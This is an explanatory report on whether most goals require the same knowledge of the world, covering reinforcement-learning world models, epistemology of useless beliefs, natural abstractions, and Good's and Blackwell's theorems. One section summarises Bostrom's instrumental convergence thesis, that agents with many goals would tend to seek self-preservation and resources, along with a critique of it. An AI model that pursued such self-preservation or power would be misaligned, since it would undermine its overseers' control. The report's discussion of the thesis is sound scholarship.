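# Does almost every goal require the same knowledge of the world?

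## Goals, world models and three senses of goal-independence

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others, such as an animal, a company, a person or a piece of software. Agents differ in what they want and what they know. Psychologists of learning have long asked how far differences in goals explain differences in knowledge. The question has returned in machine learning, where engineers train a system on one set of goals and want to know whether what it has learned will be useful for another. One answer is that the goal hardly matters, because the world works the same way for every agent, and any agent that wants to get much done in it has to learn roughly the same things.

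Suppose a shipping company and a bird-watcher use the same harbour. The company wants its container ships in and out on schedule, and the bird-watcher wants to see as many species as possible before dark. Both need to know the tides, because the ships need depth in the channel and wading birds feed on the mud uncovered at low water. Both also need to know the weather and when the harbour authority closes the outer pier. But only the company needs to know how long the cranes take to unload a ship and which cargoes customs will hold up, and only the bird-watcher needs to be able to tell a dunlin from a sanderling at two hundred metres. Some facts about the harbour, such as the number of barnacles on the north wall, are useful to neither.

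### States, actions and rewards

The usual vocabulary for such questions comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical score. A *state*, s, describes the world at one moment, including the height of the tide, the position of each ship and where the birds are. An *action*, a, is something the agent can do in that state, such as entering the channel or waiting outside it. The *transition rule*, P(s'|s,a), gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s'. If one loaded ship in fifty runs aground when it enters at half tide, then P(aground | half tide, enter) = 0.02.

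A *goal* is a ranking of outcomes. In this setting it usually takes the form of a *reward*, r(s), a number that says how good it is for the agent to be in state s. A *policy*, π, is a rule for choosing actions. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the total reward an agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows its policy, with later rewards counting for less: each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Q(s,a) is the same total for an agent that starts by taking action a. These quantities fit together in one equation:

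Q(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a) × [r(s') + γV(s')]

The sum runs over every state s' that might come next. Each term is the reward there plus the discounted value of continuing from there, weighted by the probability of moving to s'. The transition probabilities P describe the world, the reward r describes what the agent wants, and Q and V depend on both.

This separation makes goal-independent knowledge seem possible. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) includes the task in the reward and the policy but not in the transition rule. It assumes that once the agent has acted, what happens next does not directly depend on the agent's goal. For example, the tide comes in at the same hour whatever a ship is carrying. Tasks that carry information about the world are an exception, since a crew ordered to clear ice from the deck can infer something about the weather. All agents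 in a given place therefore share one transition rule, but they may not all learn it, or learn the same parts of it.

### What counts as a world model

A *world model* is information inside an agent that lets it predict how the world will change, including in response to its own actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines it more precisely as any approximation of the transition rule with bounded error, meaning that its probability for each transition is within some ε of the true one. If ε is 0.01 and the model gives a 0.02 chance of running aground, the true chance is between 0.01 and 0.03.

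Other researchers define "world model" differently. Zhu counts any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics, though not necessarily all of them. For Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, a representation of the present state is enough, even if the system can't work out what an action would do. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns the camera picture into a position on a simplified floor plan. But they also look inside the system, and good predictions alone don't qualify. A program could predict every next board in noughts and crosses by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

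The disagreement affects what it means for two agents to have "the same" model. A lookup table for noughts and crosses and a program that applies the game's rules make identical predictions, so they have the same world model if judged by predictive accuracy, even though they have almost nothing in common internally. Predictions are the natural thing to compare when asking whether knowledge depends on goals, because agents use them to plan. But much of the evidence about neural networks concerns their internals, and it is easy to mistake a claim about one for a claim about the other.

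### Planning, and knowing what pays

An agent can act well without consulting a model. A *model-based* agent has an explicit estimate of the transition rule, uses it to predict the results of each course of action, and picks the best. A *model-free* agent keeps only what it has learned from experience, either Q-values, which record how well each action has worked in each state, or just a policy. On an ordinary day, a pilot with a chart would be indistinguishable from a ferryman who has made the crossing ten thousand times and steers by feel. But if the landing stage moved, the pilot could use the same chart to plan a new route, while the ferryman would have to relearn the crossing through practice.

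*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) describes a maze that shows how little the ferryman's sort of knowledge may contain. One room holds the reward, every action has a fixed result, and a room d steps from the goal has value γ^d. With γ = 0.9, a room two steps away is worth 0.81 and a room three steps away about 0.73. The values record only distance to the goal. If two rooms are both three steps from it, the values don't determine which of the two a given door leads to, so an agent that now wants to reach one of those rooms in particular can't tell which door to take. Researchers call two world models value-equivalent when they agree on the values, even if they differ in other predictions.

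The distinction between the two kinds of agent is less sharp than this suggests, though. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, one can calculate approximate transition probabilities from its policy alone, whether or not anyone gave it an explicit model. But they also prove that if an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, even a perfect policy is not enough to derive a useful estimate of those probabilities.

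Psychologists have studied a version of this problem in rats. In the earliest experiment on *latent learning*, in 1929, one group of rats ran a maze with no food in it while another group found food in the goal box from the start. When the experimenters put food in the maze for the first group too, those rats quickly caught up, apparently because they had already been learning the layout. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* reviews experiments in which the way animals were first exposed to the maze made a considerable difference to what they gained from it. The psychologist Edward Tolman held that rats in such experiments form a "cognitive map". His "sunburst" maze of the 1940s was a critical test of whether rats would take a new short cut to the food when the familiar path was blocked. The meta-analysis *Tolman's Sunburst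 Maze 80 Years on* finds that the result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence of short cuts. So rats do seem to learn something about a place without a reward, but it is doubtful how closely what they learn resembles a map.

### Overlap, sameness and sufficiency

The idea that all agents must learn the same things about the world, whatever their goals, can have several meanings, and people often treat an argument for one meaning as support for another.

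The *overlap claim* is that most goals in a rich world require much of the same knowledge. A world is rich if it has many states, long chains of cause and effect, and resources and obstacles that affect many outcomes, as the harbour does but a coin toss does not. The *sameness claim* is that learners with different goals end up with the same world model. The *sufficiency claim* is that the world model learned under one goal is good enough to plan for any other goal. The overlap claim is about what goals require, so it could be true even if nobody had learned anything yet, whereas the other two are about the models learners acquire.

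"Most goals" also needs care. To ask whether most goals make power worth having, Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, made a similar phrase precise by imagining an agent whose goal is drawn at random. Swapping the scores of any two outcomes leaves the probability of the whole assignment unchanged, and no region of possible scores is ruled out in advance. This is a sensible way to represent ignorance about an agent, but it gives an odd population of goals. If every arrangement of gulls on the pier is scored at random between 0 and 1, two arrangements will almost never get the same score, so nearly every goal in the population depends on where the gulls are. The shipping company's goal doesn't, and a result about most goals in this random sense may be a poor guide to the goals that companies, animals or engineers' systems have.

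The company and the bird-watcher show that two goals can require overlapping knowledge without requiring the same knowledge. Suppose the tides, the weather and the pier closures make up nine tenths of what each of them needs. Their models will still differ in the remaining tenth, which includes the cranes and the dunlins. What a goal requires can also differ from what a learner picks up. The company's ships never leave the dredged channel, so its records contain nothing about the mudflats, even if a survey of the mudflats would have helped it.

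Two learners can also have the same model when the knowledge their goals require doesn't overlap. If the company and the bird-watcher memorise the same almanac, they will have the same model, though neither goal required most of it. Shared knowledge therefore doesn't show what the learners' goals required, since they may have learned from the same source.

Two agents with different goals can share the same world model even if it is insufficient for almost any third goal. Suppose a customs officer wants deep water over a sandbar tonight so that the patrol launch can cross it, and a smuggler wants shallow water so that it can't. In the simplest version of the case, both need to predict only whether there will be two metres of water over the bar at each hour until dawn, so their world models can be identical even though their goals are opposed. That model would be nearly useless to the bird-watcher,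 because it contains no information about birds, mud or the pier.

Sufficiency can hold without sameness. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that first explores an environment without any reward and records what happens. It then receives a reward function, possibly one chosen to be difficult, and has to plan from its records alone. With high probability, their method produces a near-optimal plan for every reward function it receives, however many there are. It does not need an accurate estimate of the whole transition rule, because it can ignore states that no policy has more than a tiny chance of reaching. One of the paper's examples is a state that even the best policy reaches only once in a million attempts.

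Suppose two explorers hold models that agree on everything except what happens after the one-in-a-million state. In one model it is a dead end, and in the other it leads back to safety. If an attempt lasts ten steps and the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, this disagreement can change the expected total of any plan by at most 0.00001. Both models are therefore good enough for every such goal, even though they differ. This depends partly on the cap on rewards, since a goal that valued the one-in-a-million state a million times more than everything else would make the disagreement matter. The result also doesn't establish the sufficiency claim itself. The agent that Jin and colleagues describe explores in order to cover its environment. The company has containers to deliver, and the theorem doesn't show that a model built up while delivering them would cover the environment too.

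### Two neighbouring theses

Two better-known theses sound much like these claims. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the standard statement of both. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. "Intelligence" here means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that certain intermediate aims, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, would improve the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. Orthogonality is about which combinations of ability and goal are possible. It is compatible with two equally able agents,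 such as a shipping company and a bird-watcher, knowing almost none of the same facts. Instrumental convergence is about what agents will pursue. Bostrom expects them to value "many kinds of information", but agents with different goals may still seek different information.

The convergence thesis has a weakness that the claims about knowledge share. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's formulation conflates what would help an agent's goals succeed with what the agent will in fact pursue. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it. Similarly, a fact may be useful for a goal even if the agent never tries to learn it. Bostrom accepts this point about knowledge. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own, and when knowledge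 takes time to acquire or space to store, an agent might prefer to have less. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that the orthogonality thesis assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values, whereas evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a weak reply to Bostrom, whose thesis concerns which agents are possible in principle. The history of the ones that happened to evolve doesn't settle that. It is a stronger objection to the sameness claim, the idea that learners end up with the same world model whatever they want. If need steers learning, organisms with different needs should come to know different things about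 the same shore. It's unclear how much their knowledge would differ, since an oystercatcher and a fox both have to keep track of the tide.

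## The argument from shared knowledge, premise by premise

The online essay *Abstractions are not Natural* rejects the idea that different minds will come to think about the world in the same terms. A reader's comment beneath it gives a compact version of the argument on the other side. The commenter thinks that a shared environment has a small number of "levers" that control much of what happens in the long run. Beings with long-term goals will want to control the levers whatever those goals are, so their needs will be much alike. Applied to knowledge and written out in full, the argument goes like this:

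1. In a rich world, the outcomes that different goals rank depend largely on the same causes.
2. To act well for a goal, an agent has to know the causes of its success.
3. Most goals have the same means and obstacles, such as energy, tools, other agents and the laws of physics.
4. Learning gives agents the knowledge that success requires.
5. So learners with different goals end up with the same world model.

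The first three premises lead to the overlap claim, which is about what goals require. The premise about learning turns this into a claim about learners, the sameness claim, which is the conclusion. Goals such as running a bicycle factory or finding a cure for malaria make the argument plausible, but keeping one room at 20 degrees or counting blades of grass fits it less well.

### Common causes and shared means

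The factory and the malaria laboratory both depend on electricity, passable roads, trained staff and a stable currency. A drought that empties the reservoir behind the local hydroelectric dam could stop the factory's welding robots and thaw the laboratory's samples. So their outcomes have common causes, but an agent can depend on a cause without needing to know about it. Both organisations would be in trouble if the air held half as much oxygen, but neither has to plan for this because the amount doesn't change. A cause is worth knowing about if it varies and the agent could do something different in response.

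A thermostat is a counterexample to the premise that acting well requires knowing the causes of success. Suppose a room loses 100 watts of heat for every degree it is warmer than the air outside, and it has a 3,000-watt heater. A thermostat that turns the heater on below 20 degrees and off above it will keep the room close to 20 whenever the outside temperature is between −10 and 20. The room's temperature depends on the weather, the windows and the number of people inside, but the thermostat has no information about any of them. It uses feedback, measuring the room's temperature and switching the heater on or off to correct it.

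People can cure a disease without knowing why the cure works, too, although curing disease looks like a much better case for that premise. The Royal Navy was preventing scurvy with lemon juice by about 1800, more than a century before anyone identified vitamin C. Knowing only that the juice worked stopped being enough when the navy later switched to lime juice, which contains much less of the vitamin, and men on polar expeditions fell ill again.

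The thermostat's job is also easy only because it is so limited. An agent that had to keep the room at 20 degrees for a century, without an hour's lapse, would have to deal with power cuts, worn-out parts, fires and developers who want to knock the building down. It would need to know a good deal of what the factory's managers know. Counting grass also requires more knowledge when the task is longer. At one blade a second, counting the five hundred blades in a flowerpot takes less than nine minutes, and the counter needs to know little more than how to count and keep her place. A lawn with a million blades takes more than eleven days without a break, so she also has to think about food, sleep, rain and whoever mows the lawn. The premises about causes and means are therefore most plausible for goals that take a long time or have to succeed under many different conditions, which is presumably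 why the commenter wrote about long-term goals.

Even when two agents need the same means, such as electricity, they may need different facts about it. The factory's managers follow the price of electricity hour by hour because they can move the welding to the night shift. The laboratory's directors mainly want to know whether the freezers will ever lose power.

The overlap claim can also be true on one measure and false on another. Measured by topic, the factory and the laboratory have much in common, since both need to know about electricity, wages, transport and the law. But the laboratory may also keep a copy of the malaria parasite's genome, which is about 23 million letters long and of no use for making bicycles, so the two would share very little of their knowledge if we measured it by the amount of information.

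### From useful knowledge to learned knowledge

The premise about learning takes the argument from the claim that knowledge is useful for a goal to the claim that whoever pursues the goal will learn it. Competition gives this premise some support in the case of the factory. A firm that never finds out what steel costs will probably go bankrupt, so the surviving factories are ones whose managers know. The reward-is-enough hypothesis, that maximising reward in a rich environment could by itself produce the abilities we associate with intelligence, relies on a similar idea. But competition only removes firms that do worse than their rivals. If no firm understands why a certain weld cracks, they can all stay in business.

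The laboratory may need a fact about the parasite that nobody will discover for fifty years, so knowledge can be necessary for success without the researchers having it. *Abstractions are not Natural* makes this point more generally. Even if general relativity is in some objective sense the correct way to think about gravity, an agent might not care about gravity, might live before anyone has developed the mathematics, might have a brain that can't handle it, or might have only goals for which Newton's mechanics is good enough.

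Learners can also pick up knowledge their goals don't require. After eleven days on the lawn, the woman counting grass will know when the neighbours let their dog out, though this doesn't help her count. Like the shared almanac, such knowledge can make learners' models more alike than their goals require if they live in the same place, or less alike if they don't.

The argument also has to get from overlapping knowledge to the same knowledge, and that step fails even if agents learn perfectly. Suppose each of three agents learns about exactly the two things it needs to know about. A shipping company learns about the tides and the price of grain, a bird-watcher about the tides and the habits of geese, and a farmer about the price of grain and the habits of geese, which eat the crop. Any two of them share half of what they know, but nothing is known to all three. The argument would need a further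 premise, perhaps that the same few things matter to every goal and everything else is negligible. Without it, overlap between pairs of agents doesn't guarantee that all of them have any knowledge in common, let alone the same model of the world.

### True beliefs as a means to any end

Philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief have an older version of the argument. In *Epistemic Normativity* (1993), Hilary Kornblith asks why anyone should care whether their beliefs meet standards such as being well supported by evidence. He thinks the meaning of words like "justified" can't be enough of a reason, because another culture might have different standards and different words to match, and we would still want to know which standards to adopt. He looks for the reason in what people want.

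Stephen Stich had already proposed something similar, judging a person's way of forming beliefs by how well it brings about the things the person values for their own sake, such as health, happiness or the welfare of their children. These need not include truth. Kornblith replies with the example of a buyer choosing between two toasters. She works out the consequences of buying each one, decides how much those consequences matter, and does some arithmetic. Suppose she cares only about happiness and her mind produces whatever beliefs make her happiest. It will give her the most pleasant beliefs about what the toasters do and what she values, so she won't find out which toaster would actually make her happier. Kornblith concludes that anyone who cares about anything has a practical reason to want a mind that reliably produces truths, whether or not they care about truth itself. He allows that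 other qualities matter too, since a perfectly accurate mind that took too long over every decision would be of little use.

This is a good argument for the premise that success requires knowledge, at least for agents that choose by comparing consequences, which a thermostat doesn't do. But Kornblith's conclusion is about how reliable beliefs should be, whatever their subject. The toaster buyer could be as reliable about toasters as a bird-watcher is about waders, even if they shared almost no beliefs.

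In *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity*, McGrath helps to close this gap by noting that the beliefs that settle a choice rest on a vast set of other beliefs. If the buyer wants the beliefs that settle her choice to be true, she should want the ones they rest on to be true as well. To predict what a toaster will do, she relies on beliefs about electricity, bread, shops and the honesty of reviewers, many of which would be useful for other purposes. This is the most promising route from Kornblith's argument to the overlap claim.

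McGrath also finds a weakness in the toaster case. Kornblith assumes that a mind designed for happiness would produce mostly false beliefs. But it might produce true beliefs about oncoming cars, steep drops and toasters, where mistakes are dangerous, and comforting false beliefs about politics, religion or one's own popularity. Kornblith hasn't shown that a person would do better with the truth about everything than with this mixture. McGrath thinks it is an open question whether people could manage the mixture, since they might not be able to keep the two ways of forming beliefs separate. If they could, agents with different values might agree about cars but disagree about much else.

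A further problem is that a good policy needn't give a strong reason in every case. McGrath has a reason to wear a seat belt whenever he drives, but the reason is weak when he is only moving the car from the driveway to a quiet street. He uses the comparison to argue that evidence gives us reasons for belief, and that these reasons don't come from the general benefits of having true beliefs. Similarly, having true beliefs may be useful in general without any particular truth being useful. *An Account of Epistemic Normativity* (Willoughby 2022) defends a view similar to Kornblith's, that following the norms of good belief is useful in many ways, but this would not show that every agent needs the same beliefs either.

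### Truths that nobody needs

In a 2003 article, Thomas Kelly gave examples of truths that did not interest him at all. A Harvard seminar handout, *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), lists some of them: whether Bertrand Russell was right-handed, whether the American politician Hubert Humphrey was an only child, and whether a certain street in Bakersfield, California, is one-way. Another is the ending of a film Kelly hasn't seen, which he would rather not know.

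Kelly was arguing against the view that believing in line with the evidence is just a way of pursuing one's goals. If he has no goal that a belief about Humphrey's siblings would serve, then on that view he has no reason to believe what the evidence shows, but he thinks he plainly does. Mueller and Diaz tested such cases on people without philosophical training. Many found it hard to accept the cases as Kelly had constructed them, though they generally shared his judgment about what a person in such a case should believe. The examples matter more to the argument from shared knowledge than Kelly's use of them does, because most truths are probably like the one about Humphrey, and a goal can be very demanding without requiring any of them.

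Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that knowing trivial facts can do harm, because minds are limited, and that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities". He was arguing against the principle that people should believe everything that follows logically from what they already believe. A belief that it will rain implies that it will rain or Humphrey was an only child, that it will rain or Russell was left-handed, and so on without end. In *Notes on Practical Reasoning*, Harman (2011) adds that inference takes time and limited resources, so it isn't rational to use them on drawing such consequences. Harman (1984) applies the rule only to beliefs that a person holds explicitly, because a large number of implicit beliefs doesn't by itself produce clutter. Someone who knows how to compare numbers implicitly believes that 4,018 is less than 4,019 without having to store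 that belief.

The book also has an "interest condition", which allows a new belief only if the person is interested in whether it is true. Feldman (1989), in *Review of Change in View*, objects that Harman never makes clear what goal these rules serve. If a boss rewarded employees for holding trivial beliefs, perhaps they ought to hold many of them. This is a fair criticism of Harman's theory, but it further weakens the sameness claim, because it suggests that even what counts as clutter depends on the agent's goals.

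Harman also thinks people can't remember the original justifications for most of their beliefs and shouldn't try, because the justifications would be clutter too. If a person keeps only her conclusions and her goals later change, she can't go back to the evidence to answer questions she didn't have when she first saw it.

Jane Friedman developed Harman's point in *Junk Beliefs and Interest-Driven Epistemology* (2018). As Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota explain in *In Defense of Clutter* (2022), she calls a subject "junk" for a person at a given time if having beliefs or knowledge about it would serve none of the person's interests then. She holds that one must not believe junk, however good the evidence for it, and concludes that evidence alone never demands belief. If she is right, two perfectly rational people with the same evidence may be required to believe different things because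 their interests differ.

Balcerak Jackson and colleagues think that this goes too far. Suppose you have good evidence that it will rain, and that your neighbour will take an umbrella to work if it does. You don't care whether your neighbour takes one, but the question crosses your mind. It would be odd to criticise you for concluding that your neighbour will. They think any mistake lies in considering the question, so they replace Friedman's rule about beliefs with a rule that one ought not to ask or consider questions whose answers would serve none of one's interests. In another of their cases, somebody has hidden directions to a large sum of money in a book of bird trivia. A reader who wants only the money will pick up facts about birds, and there's nothing wrong with remembering them, but she shouldn't stop to wonder whether barnacle geese lay more eggs than northern shovelers.

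Their version leaves more room for overlap, because people can keep whatever they come across, but what they learn still depends on their goals. Someone who isn't looking for the money may never open the book, and a bird-watcher who opens it will ask different questions. One of Friedman's later cases shows the same thing for a goal much like counting grass. If you are counting the windows of the Chrysler Building and time is short, you could also learn a lot about the people going in and out of the station nearby, but you would probably lose count.

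The strength of the case against clutter also depends on which resources are scarce. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues doubt that people are short of storage space. They worry more that useless beliefs make retrieving useful ones slower or less accurate. An agent that could store and search everything with little effort would have much less reason to avoid junk, though acquiring it would still take time.

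### Not knowing in advance what will matter

The best reply to Kelly, Harman and Friedman is that we can't tell in advance which truths will matter. Kelly may have to drive through Bakersfield one day. *In Defense of Clutter* describes a person who, years after moving house, still remembers that a burner on her old stove ran hot. That fact is junk for her now, but it wouldn't be if the new owner called to ask about it. A trivial truth can also help someone work out an important one. *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* records Kelly's answer that some truths would not in fact advance any of his goals. But that is partly a prediction about his own future, and he could be wrong.

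The reply is right that an agent should sometimes learn things for which it has no present use. How much it should learn depends on how likely the knowledge is to be useful, how much it would help, and how long it takes to learn. Suppose it takes a minute to learn which way the street in Bakersfield runs, and there is one chance in a million that this will ever save Kelly an hour. The expected saving is 0.0036 seconds, far less than the minute spent learning. Now suppose that someone who has just moved to a harbour town can learn to read a tide table in ten minutes, with an even chance that this will save her an hour. The expected saving is half an hour, so she should learn it even if she has no plans to go near the water. Uncertainty about the future is therefore a reason to learn things that would be useful in many possible futures, such as general principles and ways of finding things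 out. It is a weak reason to learn isolated facts, particularly if one can look them up when they are needed.

Stephen Grimm, another philosopher the handout discusses, extends the reply from one's own future goals to other people's. A truth that is useless to me might help you, and Grimm thinks we are obliged to preserve things that could be useful to others. The handout objects that this would forbid me to crumple up a random piece of paper, in case somebody needed a smooth one. The mere possibility of usefulness is too weak a standard, since every truth meets it and no agent can learn every truth.

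The odds that a piece of knowledge will be useful also differ from person to person. A factory manager who doesn't know what the next ten years will bring still has better reason to learn about steel than about geese, and the reverse is true of a bird-watcher. The reply widens the range of things that both should know, especially if their goals might change, but they would still be betting on different knowledge. It doesn't apply at all to the ending of the film, which Kelly wants not to know.

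### Different ends, different concepts

Two agents can also sort the same facts differently. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues against John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction here is a compact summary that keeps the information relevant for prediction and drops the rest, as "tree" does for many arrangements of wood and leaves. The hypothesis is that some abstractions are natural, meaning that a wide variety of minds will converge on them. The essay's thesis is that when minds share abstractions, this is almost entirely because the minds are similar, and hardly at all because of any fact about the world.

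The essay considers what would count as evidence against the hypothesis. A system with a colour camera will form the concept "blue" and one with a black-and-white camera won't, but a defender can attribute this to the difference in their senses. Someone on North Sentinel Island, whose people live apart from the industrial world, has no concept of a laptop because he has never seen one. A tarantula would have no concept of Bulgaria even after lectures on its history, because its brain is too limited. To exclude these cases, the defender has to restrict the hypothesis to minds with similar senses, surroundings and limits on memory and processing.

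The essay then argues that the minds must also have similar goals. It describes a game on a six-by-six board of pixels, each black or white. A player moves a cursor one square at a time and can flip the colour of the pixel it is on. System A scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. System B scores a point for each white pixel on the outer rim and each black pixel in the four-by-four square inside it. The two systems are otherwise identical, and both must play using a short program, so neither can use a long table that lists what to do at every pixel. The author expects A to form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B to form "outer rim" and "middle square". This is a thought experiment, but the prediction is plausible because A needs to know only a pixel's row to decide what colour it should be, whereas B needs to know its row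 and column.

The example shows less about world models than it seems to, because the two systems could have identical world models, as this report uses the term, and still divide up the board differently. Both have to know how the cursor moves and that flipping a pixel switches it between black and white. Those facts make up the game's whole transition rule, and they are the same for A and B. The concepts that differ are about which pixels should be black, so they belong to the scoring. One of the essay's commenters similarly argues that if "nature" means only the board, then the top half and the middle square aren't in nature, because they come from the utility functions.

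The same commenter suggests letting both systems play on one board. A now has to predict what B will do, so it has a reason to learn the concepts "outer rim" and "middle square". The two goals agree about 18 of the 36 pixels and conflict over the other 18 (the ten rim pixels in the top half and the eight middle pixels in the bottom half). If A can't tell which pixels are in conflict, it will waste moves on ones that B is going to flip back. This is a good argument for overlap in a world that contains other agents, because their goals are part of what one has to know about. But A has reason to understand B's concepts only to the extent that B gets in its way.

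The essay's example from nature is the dance honeybees use to tell one another where to find flowers. Bees need to know what the dance means, but most people don't. A defender of the sameness claim might answer that people can learn it, so the concept is available to very different minds. The essay replies that people learned it only because some of them wanted to understand bees, and that it took years of study. The sameness claim requires that different minds will acquire the same concepts, and the fact that they could doesn't show that they will.

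Another commenter, who defends the hypothesis, concedes some of this. On this view, minds can converge only if they share most of their environment and their goals require "fairly general-purpose capabilities", which the minds must also achieve. They don't need similar goals or senses. People can't see infrared or radio waves, for example, but both became useful concepts as people's abilities grew. The commenter expects convergence because they think any reasoning that is both efficient and correct will use natural abstractions. An agent could in principle predict the world without them, for instance by simulating it particle by particle, but this would take an enormous amount of computation or data. It could also use abstractions that don't fit the world, but then its predictions would be wrong. The commenter accepts that the hypothesis would be false if capable systems with different goals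 failed to converge.

This is a better position than the one the essay attacks, and the pixel game doesn't refute it, because the game doesn't require general-purpose capabilities. Keeping a room at 20 degrees with an ordinary heater doesn't require them either. But the position is also narrower, since it claims convergence only for agents that have demanding enough goals and are good enough at achieving them. The defender says that narrower or weaker agents will typically use only some of the natural abstractions. Two such agents could therefore use only natural abstractions and still share few concepts.

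## What all goals agree on about information

Decision theorists have proved two results about information that hold for every goal, from counting grass to curing malaria. I. J. Good's theorem of 1967 shows that free information never lowers the result an agent can expect. David Blackwell's theorem shows exactly when one source of information is at least as good as another for every goal. These theorems guarantee only a little overlap between goals, so the claim that almost every goal requires the same knowledge has to rest mostly on facts about the world.

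### Free information

Good was answering a question from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Suppose you are thinking of betting on a horse called Eclipse. Its probability of winning is one number given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything you know about the race. Some philosophers held that a probability is a logical relation between a statement and a body of evidence. On that view both numbers are correct, so Ayer asked why you should base your bet on the second. Good answered that an agent who uses more evidence can expect to make better choices. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out his answer step by step.

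The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, Torsell's subject, made a closely related argument in 1931. In one of her examples, a photographer must decide whether to travel to a country town on Sunday to take pictures that need fine weather. Suppose fine weather and rain are equally likely, and the trip would earn her £60 if it is fine and lose her £40 if it rains. Going is worth 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = £10 on average and staying at home is worth nothing, so she should go. Now suppose she can first look at a free forecast that is right 80% of the time. After a forecast of fine weather, going is worth 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 40 = £40 on average. After a forecast of rain, it is worth 0.2 × 60 − 0.8 × 40 = −£20, so she stays at home. The two forecasts are equally likely, so if she looks first she makes £20 on average instead of £10.

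The general proof compares two orders of doing things. Let f(a,k) be the probability of observing result k multiplied by the expected utility of action a given that result. Then

Σₖ maxₐ f(a,k) ≥ maxₐ Σₖ f(a,k)

On the left, the agent looks first and picks the best action for each result, while on the right it picks one action for all of them. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that has looked can still do the same thing every time. For the photographer, the left side is 20 + 0 and the right side is 20 − 10. The two sides are equal if one action is best whatever the result. For example, if fine weather would earn her £200, going would still be worth £8 after a forecast of rain, so she should go either way and the forecast would be worth nothing to her.

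An observation is "free" only if it has no drawback for the agent. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that Kelly should find out how the film ends, and it doesn't conflict with Harman's advice about clutter, because clutter is a drawback. The theorem also assumes that looking doesn't change the thing observed. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and uses it up by lighting it to check.

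The agent also has to know that it will respond sensibly to what it learns. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, describes an agent that overreacts. It can do nothing, or take a gamble that pays 20 in one state and loses 30 in the other, so it should gamble only if the good state has a probability above 3/5. The evidence should raise the probability from 1/2 to 9/16, but the agent raises it to 5/8 and gambles. It then loses 1.875 on average, and would have done better without the evidence.

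Good's theorem also depends on which theory of choice the agent follows. Evidential decision theory judges an action partly by the outcomes it is evidence for, even those it wouldn't cause. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she expected you to take that box and leave a second one holding a thousand dollars. Evidential theorists take only the closed box, because doing so is evidence that the million is there. Skyrms imagines the predictor offering a free look inside the closed box before the choice. Evidential theorists would turn it down, because after looking they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and that would be evidence that the closed box was empty.

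The result can also fail when other agents are involved. *Value of Information in Social Learning* (2025) shows that when people learn from one another's choices, a more informative source can lower some people's payoffs.

Within these limits, Good's theorem applies to every goal, but it shows only that free information isn't harmful. For example, learning whether Hubert Humphrey was an only child has zero value for both the photographer and the malaria laboratory, so it harms neither. To find out whether different goals need the same information, one has to compare sources.

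### Ranking sources for every goal

A source of information is a table of probabilities, P(m|s), giving the chance of each message m in each state s. The state could be tomorrow's weather or an unknown fact about how the world works, such as how often boats run aground at half tide. The second kind of state makes the comparison relevant to world models, and QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* notes that the state can be treated as an unknown parameter.

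Source Q is a *garbling* of source P if someone who sees only P's messages could produce Q's by adding noise. In symbols, there must be a table of probabilities M(n|m) such that

Q(n|s) = Σₘ P(m|s) × M(n|m)

for every state s and every message n. M says how often to replace message m with message n. It can depend on the message but not on the state, since otherwise the "noise" could smuggle in new information. For example, an accurate weather report becomes one that is right 80% of the time if somebody reverses one report in five at random.

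Blackwell's theorem says that the following conditions are equivalent:

- Q is a garbling of P.
- For every goal, every set of available actions and every set of starting beliefs, an agent that sees P can expect at least as good a result as one that sees Q.
- P spreads the agent's beliefs at least as widely as Q does, around the same average.

Two states that are equally likely at the start illustrate the last condition. A source that is right 80% of the time moves the probability of the first state to 0.8 or 0.2, and one that is right 60% of the time moves it to 0.6 or 0.4. Both pairs average 0.5, but the first is more spread out. The weaker source is also a garbling of the stronger one, because reversing a random third of the stronger source's reports leaves 60% of them right.

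Two fair coins show how much the theorem leaves open. Call the results bit 1 and bit 2. One agent scores a point for guessing bit 1, another for guessing bit 2, and a third for guessing whether the bits match. Their expected scores are:

| What the agent sees | Guess bit 1 | Guess bit 2 | Guess whether they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bit 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
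| Bit 1, right 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

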